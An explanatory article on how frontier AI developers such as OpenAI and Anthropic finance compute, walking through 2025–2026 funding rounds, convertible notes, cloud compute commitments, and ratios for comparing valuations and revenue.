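# Funding races among frontier AI developers: comparing the investment rounds and cloud partnerships of OpenAI and its rivals

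## Why frontier AI developers need outside money, and the forms it takes

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial-intelligence models of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else, while Google, Meta and SpaceX also have older businesses. All five spend heavily on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Developers either buy chips or rent capacity in other companies' data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot yet pay for all the compute they want out of earnings, so they raise tens of billions of dollars at a time from investors. Some of their largest investors also sell them compute.

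### What the money pays for

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, the developer runs a vast number of calculations over data and adjusts the model's internal values until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Developers pay for training before the model has earned anything, and the cost covers more than the final run that produces a released model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's compute and finances, also counts experiments at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that developers never release. Inference costs rise with use, and so roughly with revenue, but the developer has to secure the chips before the customers arrive.

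The industry measures data centres by their electrical power capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts. This is also a rough measure of compute, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers, the racks of chips that do the calculating, make up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

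To put purchase and running costs on one scale, Epoch AI spreads each purchase over the years it stays useful and adds a charge for the capital tied up in it. A billion dollars' worth of servers then costs about $240 million a year, and a billion dollars' worth of buildings about $130 million, because buildings last longer. The whole gigawatt costs roughly $8.5 billion a year, but that total depends heavily on how long the computing equipment stays useful. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

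Electricity is a smaller part of costs than news coverage suggests. A gigawatt of servers uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year at the 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model, with servers running at 71% of capacity and cooling and other overheads adding 14%. The scarcity of large grid connections matters more than the price of power. Power figures are also hard to compare because some companies count only the power that reaches the servers, while others count the whole site. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

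Staff are the other large expense. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic had about $9.7 billion of expenses and $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025. Compute accounted for about $6.8 billion of the expenses, and salaries and everything else for the remaining $2.9 billion. These figures are uncertain, but errors in them are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between expenses and revenue.

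Developers also have to pay much of the bill, or at least commit to paying it, before the revenue exists. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Its commitments to suppliers are far firmer than its customers' commitments to it. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

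A developer that waits for demand before renting capacity pays more for it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its multi-year deals, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme.

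Frontier AI developers do not always spend money as fast as they raise it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, and found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The money has done less to cover Anthropic's past losses than to make very large future contracts possible. Other developers have needed outside money more urgently. Before SpaceX bought it, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Even the richest companies building AI are close to spending more than their own businesses bring in. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and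 the software company Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

### The companies involved

OpenAI had the most compute of the specialist developers in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2025 and has been buying compute quickly since. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026.

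Google trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and rents out computing capacity, some of it to rival developers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for its models largely with advertising revenue. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, entered the field by acquiring xAI (Tamsut, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, 2026). It had $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026, part of it from leasing computing capacity to others (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026).

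The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. They own data centres and rent out the computing capacity inside them, as do Oracle and smaller specialists such as Fluidstack. Nvidia sells most of the chips the industry buys on the open market, and AMD competes with it. Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into hardware. Financial investors supply money but not chips. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is a large shareholder in OpenAI, while firms such as Apollo and Blackstone mostly lend.

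Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that these companies might put their own computing needs first.

### The forms that money takes

In a funding round, a company sells investors new shares, or notes that convert into shares, on common terms. For example, a hypothetical developer called Alder agrees with its investors that it is worth $8 billion before the round, which is its pre-money valuation. The investors pay in $2 billion, so the post-money valuation is $10 billion and the new investors own a fifth of the company. Alder can spend only the $2 billion. The $10 billion is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, most of which Alder did not sell in this round. Comparing one company's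 pre-money valuation with another's post-money valuation misstates the gap between them by the size of a whole round.

A convertible note starts as a loan and turns into shares later. Suppose an investor lends Alder $100 million on a note that converts at a 20% discount in the next round. If new investors pay $10 a share in that round, the noteholder pays $8, so the $100 million becomes 12.5 million shares worth $125 million. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic this way between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and those notes are converting into non-voting shares.

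Notes of this kind can make a developer's accounts look alarming when its valuation rises. The notes become more valuable, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though the developer has not paid that money to anyone. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the difference to revalued notes.

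An ordinary loan doesn't change who owns the company. If Alder borrows $1 billion at 8%, it pays $80 million a year in interest and eventually repays the $1 billion. If it fails to pay, the lender can take whatever Alder pledged as security, perhaps its chips. Under a lease, a leasing company buys $1 billion of chips and Alder pays $240 million a year to use them for five years, or $1.2 billion in total. The leasing company may well have borrowed the money to buy the chips, so there is often a loan behind a lease, in another company's name. Much of the money for Anthropic's infrastructure has come this way.

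Cloud credits have even fewer uses. A cloud company gives Alder $200 million of computing time on its own machines in exchange for $200 million of Alder's shares. Alder can use the credits to train a model, but not to pay salaries or to buy computing time from a competing cloud.

A stock market listing lets the public buy a company's shares. Alder might sell 50 million new shares at $20 and receive $1 billion, less fees, while an early investor sells 10 million existing shares on the same day and keeps the $200 million. Press reports often combine the two amounts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives draft terms under which the company would offer about 801 million shares and existing holders another 24 million. Anthropic would receive nothing from the holders' sales.

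Investors judge all these prices against revenue, and a fast-growing company usually quotes run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, such as the latest month's revenue times twelve. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $13 billion in August 2025 and had passed $40 billion a year later. The measure is useful for a company whose sales multiply within a year, but it is a projection. For example, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 scales up to about $68 billion a year, while its revenue for the first nine months was about $33 billion.

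### Money in and promises out

The arrangements described so far supply a developer with cash or capacity, whereas a compute commitment is the developer's own contractual promise to buy or lease computing capacity over a period. Many are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If Alder commits to $1 billion a year for five years on these terms and needs only $600 million of compute in the third year, it still owes the full $1 billion for that year.

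Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion on such terms, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens a year late, the payments for it start late too.

A funding round brings a developer money, while a compute commitment obliges it to spend money. People often add the two together by mistake because companies tend to announce both on the same day as parts of one partnership. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately and the rest as Anthropic met certain milestones. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm inter.capital. Adding these figures to get $125 billion combines money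 Anthropic may receive with money it has promised to spend. It may also count the same dollars twice, since Anthropic could use some of Amazon's investment to pay for Amazon's cloud.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It also had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. The difference of about $750 billion is a poor measure of its funding shortfall because the payments are spread over many years. Only $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months, and the last obligations stretch to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The cash and credit on hand would cover that first year's payments twice over. The risk lies in the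 later payments, which have to come from revenue Anthropic has yet to earn or from further fundraising.

### Questions to put to a deal

The order matters, since the later questions are hard to answer without the sums and dates that the earlier ones establish.

1. How much of the headline sum have investors paid, and what has to happen before they pay the rest?
2. When two developers' rounds stand side by side, do the figures cover the same kinds of money and use the same kind of valuation?
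3. What are rivals spending that can pay for AI out of another business and never announce a round?
4. What does a cloud partnership oblige each side to do, and for how long?
5. How much has the developer promised its suppliers in total, and does one announced figure already contain another?
6. How much of the investors' money will return to them as payment for chips or capacity, and who bears the loss if the developer stops paying?
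7. How much computing power does the money buy, when will it be running, and how much of it will go to training?
8. Did the developer sign because a rival had, or would it have bought the same capacity anyway?
9. Which side would lose more by walking away?
10. Does the deal leave fewer companies able to build the strongest systems?

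## How to read the headline figure of a funding round

Headlines about funding rounds usually give committed capital, which is the money investors have promised. Paid-in capital is the part the company has received. The rest may arrive the next day, over several years, or never. When OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, its backers pledged $1 billion. By 2019 they had contributed only about $130 million, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*.

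Five checks show how much of a headline figure is real money:

1. Find out who has signed, and whether the document obliges them to pay.
2. Look for payments that have already happened, with dates.
3. For each later instalment, or tranche, find the date or event that makes it due, and what would let the investor refuse.
4. Establish what form the money takes: cash for shares, a loan or cloud credits.
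5. Take out anything that an earlier announcement already included.

The investor is often a better source than the developer. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so it does not have to publish quarterly accounts. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank are listed companies and have to tell their shareholders about investments as large as the ones they made in OpenAI. Readers can use these disclosures to trace most of the money in OpenAI's largest round, which it raised in early 2026.

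### What the investors signed

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and says the company expected financial investors to join later. They did, and on 31 March OpenAI (2026) reported that the round had closed with $122 billion of "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The additional $12 billion included more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through their banks.

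The two valuations are consistent. The valuation of the existing company stayed at $730 billion, and adding the $122 billion of new money gives $852 billion. Investors in the round therefore bought 122/852 of the company, or about 14%.

SoftBank's stake can be used to check the sum. SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI before the round. The new shares reduced every existing holding to 730/852 of its former percentage, which cut SoftBank's 11% to 9.4%. Its new $30 billion investment bought another 3.5%, for a total of 12.9%, which is close to the roughly 13% that SoftBank reports.

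OpenAI's $852 billion post-money valuation counts every promised dollar as if the company already had it. If Amazon had never paid the last $35 billion of its $50 billion commitment, OpenAI would have issued fewer shares at the same price, and the valuation would have been $817 billion.

SoftBank's promise was the simplest. It signed a definitive agreement, or final binding contract, to buy preferred shares in three instalments of $10 billion each. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the dates as 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, subject to customary closing conditions. Preferred shares typically rank ahead of ordinary shares if a company is sold or wound up. These turn into ordinary shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange.

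Amazon split its $50 billion investment into two contracts. Under the first, it had to pay $15 billion on 31 March, again subject to closing conditions. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) summarises the second, a separate letter covering the other $35 billion in shares. Amazon could buy those shares at any time, but it had to buy them if OpenAI listed in the United States or met certain milestones, whichever came first. If neither happened by the end of 2028, the obligation lapsed.

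Amazon left the definition of the milestones out of the public copy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes a technological milestone. Some journalists guessed that it was artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested it was not on the day of the announcement.

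The full letter, published as Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is an example of a binding promise. It fixes the number of shares at 50,895,254 and the total price at $34,999,999,447.98, or about $687.69 a share. The buyer is an Amazon subsidiary, and its parent company guarantees its obligations. If either side fails to perform, the other can ask a Delaware court to enforce the agreement, and damages are capped at the unpaid part of the $35 billion.

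Even so, Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was in bankruptcy proceedings, had agreed to sell itself or lacked the necessary regulatory approvals. The $35 billion commitment would also end if the two companies' collaboration agreement, signed the same day alongside a cloud contract, ended. The public copy omits further conditions, including some about the commercial agreements. In February, an outsider could tell that Amazon had made a serious promise, but not how likely it was to pay.

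### What they paid, and when

On 1 April, a day after OpenAI announced that the round had closed, more than half of the money was still to come. Amazon had $35 billion left to pay, SoftBank $20 billion and Nvidia at least $10 billion. A month later, Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quoted Amazon's quarterly report, which still listed the $35 billion as a commitment.

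Amazon then paid much sooner than it had to. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reported from Amazon's next quarterly filing that the company invested $13.7 billion between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion in July. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not name a milestone that had triggered the payments. It did not need one, because the letter let it buy at any time.

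According to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the *Financial Times* reported that neither trigger had been met. The newspaper's sources said Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their cloud contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Because some of the letter's conditions are secret, it is unclear whether Microsoft's objection gave Amazon a contractual right to withhold payment or just a good reason to wait.

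SoftBank made all three payments on schedule, largely with borrowed money. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) states that it raised the first $10 billion through a bridge facility, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term financing. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the July payment. To fund the October payment, SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of bonds in September, a record for high-yield corporate debt, according to Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). By November SoftBank had repaid the bridge loans.

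OpenAI doesn't have to repay any of that debt, so it simply received cash for shares. But the borrowing matters for the third check because SoftBank's later instalments depended in practice on lenders' willingness to fund SoftBank, and the headline figure doesn't show that dependence.

Nvidia and SoftBank had each paid their final $10 billion by 2 October, according to a report in *The Information* relayed by 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026). SoftBank has confirmed its payment in its results, but the date of Nvidia's payment comes only from the press report.

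| Investor | Promised | What later instalments depended on | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | Amazon's own choice, a US listing or undisclosed milestones | $15 billion by 31 March, $13.7 billion in April–June, $21.3 billion in July |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Fixed dates | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | No link to the building of data centres | Final $10 billion reported on 2 October |

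By October, about seven months after the first announcement, these three had therefore paid $110 billion of the $122 billion reported in March, or 90%. That is a good record for a round of this size, and the share is higher if the smaller investors had also paid by then.

The later payments don't show what OpenAI was worth when they arrived. SoftBank's October instalment bought shares at February's price, although OpenAI was by then discussing a much higher valuation with other investors. If OpenAI issued few other shares in between, the shares SoftBank bought for $10 billion would have been worth roughly $14 billion at the price those investors agreed in November.

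### Nvidia's letter of intent

Nvidia's $30 billion replaced a much larger proposed investment. On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia "intends" to invest "up to" $100 billion. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) notes that most headlines treated the letter as a completed deal.

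A letter of intent outlines a deal that two parties hope to make, but it normally obliges neither of them to complete it. It can still bind them on side matters, such as keeping the talks confidential or not negotiating with anyone else for a time, and some courts will enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith, but none of these duties requires a party to pay $100 billion.

A document called a "letter" may or may not bind the investor. Amazon's letter promising $35 billion commits it to buy a stated number of shares at a stated price, with a guarantor and a remedy in court. Nvidia's announcement stated only an intention to invest and a maximum amount.

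Within weeks, Nvidia warned its shareholders in its next quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI. In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that there was still no final contract and said that Nvidia had left the OpenAI plan out of the $500 billion of data-centre bookings it was forecasting. Outsiders should be slow to treat a deal as funding when the supplier leaves it out of its own sales forecast.

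Tech Times gives two accounts of why the plan changed. Negotiations had stalled by late January 2026, and some people inside Nvidia reportedly doubted OpenAI's business model. In March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing. Altman dismissed talk of a rift.

Huang's explanation is plausible, since a plan to buy private shares over several years of construction doesn't suit a company about to go public. But it can't be the full explanation if the reports about January are right. OpenAI has also since postponed its listing to 2027, and there is still no sign that the larger plan will be revived.

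The share purchase that replaced the original plan was smaller but much firmer for OpenAI. Under the original plan, OpenAI would have needed about three gigawatts of Nvidia systems in place to receive $30 billion. Under the share purchase, it had the whole $30 billion by early October 2026, when even the first gigawatt was due only sometime in the second half of that year. Either version raises the separate question of whether money from a chip supplier comes back to it as chip orders.

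### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

No investor had committed to the first valuation reported for OpenAI's next round. After Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, the company opened early talks on a private round that might value it at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. It reportedly went on to seek at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) attributes the later reduction to $1.25 trillion to a sharp fall in AI shares and investors' worries about the industry's capital spending.

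OpenAI settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors wired $11 billion on 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. This was the first closing. A round can have several closings, each a day on which investors hand over money and receive their shares, and Bloomberg's sources expected up to $9 billion more over the following weeks. On 12 November CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

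The five checks give different results here than in February. The $11 billion was smaller than the earlier headline figure, but OpenAI already had it in cash on the day the story appeared. The $15 billion is a little less certain, because "raised" can cover money that investors have signed for but not yet sent. It also includes the first $11 billion, so adding the two figures would count that money twice. The last $5 billion, which would bring the round to $20 billion, was still only expected in mid-November. Deutscher's sources did not name the investors, so for now the first check is impossible and it is unclear whether Nvidia or Amazon took part again.

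It is also unclear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. This hardly matters in a round so small relative to the company, because $20 billion buys about 1.6% of OpenAI either way. In the spring round, the same uncertainty would have shifted the valuation by $122 billion.

Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, stresses that OpenAI failed to get the terms it wanted. That is fair, since the valuation was 11% below the reported target and the expected total was a third below its own. But investors still paid over 40% more per share than in the spring, again assuming that few other new shares were issued. The cash shortfall seems more important than the price shortfall. At OpenAI's planned compute spending of about $50 billion for 2026, $15 billion would last less than four months.

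### Common misreadings

- Treating "closed" as "paid". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round* described the spring round as closed in February, when investors were still joining. The same article gave the clue, because it mentioned that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on unnamed conditions. Future dates and conditions mean that money is still outstanding, whatever verb the headline uses.

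- Taking different valuations for a change in price. Articles about the spring round quoted $730 billion, $840 billion and $852 billion, and all three are correct. They are the value before the new money, after the first $110 billion and after the full $122 billion. If the gap between two valuations equals the money raised, the price per share has not moved.

- Mistaking a running total for a new investment. SoftBank's $64.6 billion in OpenAI goes back to September 2024 and includes the $30 billion from 2026. The giveaway is a stake too large for the round. At the spring price $30 billion bought 3.5% of OpenAI, so a 13% holding has to include earlier purchases.

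- Crediting one investor with a whole group's money. In March 2025 SoftBank committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI, most of it dependent on a corporate restructuring, as set out in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, which makes $30 billion. Co-investors accounted for the rest, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). "Up to" and "co-investors" are the words to look for.

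- Adding a credit line to the round. OpenAI mentioned a credit facility of about $4.7 billion in the same announcement as the $122 billion. It had not borrowed any of it. "Facility" and "undrawn" both point to a loan that the company may never take.

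## How to compare OpenAI's rounds with Anthropic's

OpenAI and Anthropic share many investors, but they raise money on different schedules and count revenue by different rules. Comparing them requires putting every valuation on the same post-money basis and pairing it with revenue from about the same date.

### Both companies' rounds in order

Most of the amounts below come from the companies' announcements. The figures for Microsoft's 2023 investment and OpenAI's autumn 2026 round come from press reports. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) repeats what OpenAI announced in 2024 and 2025, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) collects Anthropic's announcements from Series E onwards (the letters show the order of a private company's rounds).

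| Date | Round | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead or largest investors | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Not announced |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | About $10 billion | Not announced | Microsoft | Not announced |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital | $4 billion |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | About $1 billion in January |
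| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | $4 billion in December |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | Over $5 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | $14 billion |
| February–March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | $24 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Over $47 billion |
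| November 2026 | OpenAI, first closing | $11 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion, possibly pre-money | Coatue and T. Rowe Price among others | $50 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, listing | 980 million shares at $83 | About $1.5 trillion | Public | $68 billion |

OpenAI's revenue was $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 and $2 billion a month in March 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round*. The table converts both figures to annual rates. Anthropic's $68 billion is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

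Microsoft's investments are the hardest to include in the comparison. Verdict puts their total above $13 billion by late 2025, at least $2 billion more than the two sums listed. Anthropic's early funding history is also incomplete. The company was worth around $18 billion in early 2024, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H, Valuation Reaches $965B*. The table omits Amazon's $8.0 billion of convertible notes because they were not part of a priced round.

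Anthropic's 2026 rounds included some money that had already been promised. Series G included part of the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) stated that Series H included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The other $50 billion in Series H was newly announced. Adding Series H to Amazon's April promise of up to $25 billion counts Amazon's $5 billion twice.

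The opposite mistake is also possible. Amazon's quarterly reports, which AllMind quotes, show that Amazon bought $5 billion of Series G shares in April, two months after Anthropic announced that round's total. It then bought $5 billion of Series H shares. The April purchase seems to be missing from both rounds' headline totals.

Several totals for Anthropic's listing are correct. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About 24 million of those shares came from existing holders, who received $2.0 billion, which left $79.4 billion for Anthropic. The underwriters, the banks that sold the shares to investors, also had an option to buy 147 million more from the company. Two days later, Anthropic reported that they had bought them all (Anthropic, 2026). This added $12.2 billion, bringing Anthropic's proceeds to $91.6 billion before fees.

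Anthropic also sold shares directly to selected investors at the same time, in a private placement. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* put the total at more than $100 billion. The best documented figure for comparison with a private round is $91.6 billion, though it is somewhat low because it excludes the placement.

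### Four ratios, worked for Series G and Series H

**Share of the company sold** is the amount raised divided by the post-money valuation. Anthropic sold 7.9% (30/380) in its Series G in February and 6.7% (65/965) in its Series H in May. It sold a smaller share in May even though it raised more than twice as much money.

This ratio measures how much a round dilutes existing owners, but it is a poor guide to control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but almost no votes. An investor could therefore buy a large part of Anthropic without gaining much say in how it is run.

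**Step-up in valuation** is the new pre-money valuation divided by the previous post-money valuation. Anthropic's Series H had a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, and the previous post-money valuation was $380 billion, so the step-up was 2.4. Using Series H's post-money valuation of $965 billion instead gives 2.5, but that counts the new investors' $65 billion as a gain for the existing investors.

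If a company issues few other shares between rounds, the step-up is also the paper gain on each share. Issuing shares to staff or converting notes into shares spreads the value over more shares, so the price of each rises less. Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred shares, which carry valuable extra rights, but the valuation applies their price to ordinary shares as well.

**Months between rounds** should be counted from the date one round was priced to the date the next was priced. Anthropic announced Series G on 12 February and Series H on 28 May, three and a half months apart. For OpenAI's spring round, the right date is 27 February, when OpenAI announced the price, rather than the closing date a month later.

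A short gap between rounds can mean that a company is running out of money or that investors are eager to buy. Anthropic had spent little of what it had raised, so investor eagerness better explains its Series H. OpenAI, by contrast, went back to investors in September, before its largest backers had finished paying for the spring round. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, according to Faisal's account of the *Financial Times* report. Dates alone can't show that one company's round prompted the other's.

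**Valuation over run-rate revenue** is the price investors put on each dollar of annual sales. For Anthropic, it fell by about a quarter, from 27.1 (380/14) at Series G to 20.5 (965/47) at Series H in May. Anthropic's valuation rose by a factor of 2.5 between the two rounds while its run-rate revenue rose by a factor of 3.4, so sales growth can more than account for the increase in valuation.

The multiple ignores costs, so two companies with the same multiple can have very different losses. AllMind also points out that its own multiples are too high because the valuations include Anthropic's cash. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the listing and added $91.6 billion, so by November roughly $223 billion of its $1.5 trillion valuation was cash. Subtracting that lowers the multiple at listing from 22 to about 19. OpenAI doesn't publish the cash balance needed for the same correction.

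Here are the four ratios for all the rounds since March 2025 that have an earlier price to compare with:

| Round | Share sold | Step-up | Months since last price | Valuation over run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 13.3% | 1.7 | 6 | 23 to 75 |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | 14.3% | 2.4 | 11 | 36 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 1.6% if it reaches $20 billion | 1.4 to 1.5 | 8 | 25 |
| Anthropic, Series F | 7.1% | 2.8 | 6 | 37 |
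| Anthropic, Series G | 7.9% | 1.9 | 5 | 27 |
| Anthropic, Series H | 6.7% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 21 |
| Anthropic, listing | 6.1% | About 1.5 | 6 | 22 |

OpenAI's multiple for March 2025 varies widely with the date of the revenue figure. Dividing its $300 billion valuation by the $4 billion run-rate from the previous December gives 75, while using the $13 billion run-rate from the following August gives 23. The true multiple for March lies somewhere between. Anthropic's Series F and Series H multiples are slightly too high because the company gave only a minimum for its revenue.

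OpenAI's step-up in the autumn is uncertain because the $1.25 trillion valuation may or may not include the new money. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar described the valuation as almost one and a half times that of the March round, which fits either case.

OpenAI has sold larger stakes less often than Anthropic, but the rounds dilute earlier shareholders by nearly the same amount. Someone who owned 10% of Anthropic before Series E, and neither bought nor sold shares, would own about 7.1% after the listing. A 10% stake in OpenAI from before October 2024 would likewise shrink to about 7.0% once the autumn round is full. Anthropic raised $203 billion through this dilution, and OpenAI $189 billion. These calculations leave out staff shares, converted notes and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, so they show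 the effect of the rounds, not anyone's actual stake.

### Why the revenue figures do not line up

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell some of their models through cloud companies, but they record those sales differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model from Alder, the hypothetical developer. The cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70. Under gross accounting, Alder reports $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. Under net accounting, it reports $70 of revenue and the same profit.

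Anthropic reports such sales gross and OpenAI reports them net. Both may be correct, because American accounting rules base the choice on which company controls the service before the customer receives it, and that depends on the contract.

The difference in how the two companies count revenue became public in the autumn of 2026. In September, press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. In October it emerged that someone had adjusted this figure upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Deutscher, citing the *Financial Times*, gives $50 billion on OpenAI's usual net basis. The other $20 billion is in effect the part of customers' payments that the partners kept.

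The choice between net and gross revenue can reverse a comparison. OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1,250 billion was 25 times its net revenue of $50 billion, which makes it look more expensive than Anthropic, at 22 times revenue when it listed. Counting partner sales in full raises OpenAI's revenue to $70 billion and lowers its multiple to 18, which makes Anthropic look more expensive. The gross comparison is fairer because Anthropic's $68 billion is also a gross figure.

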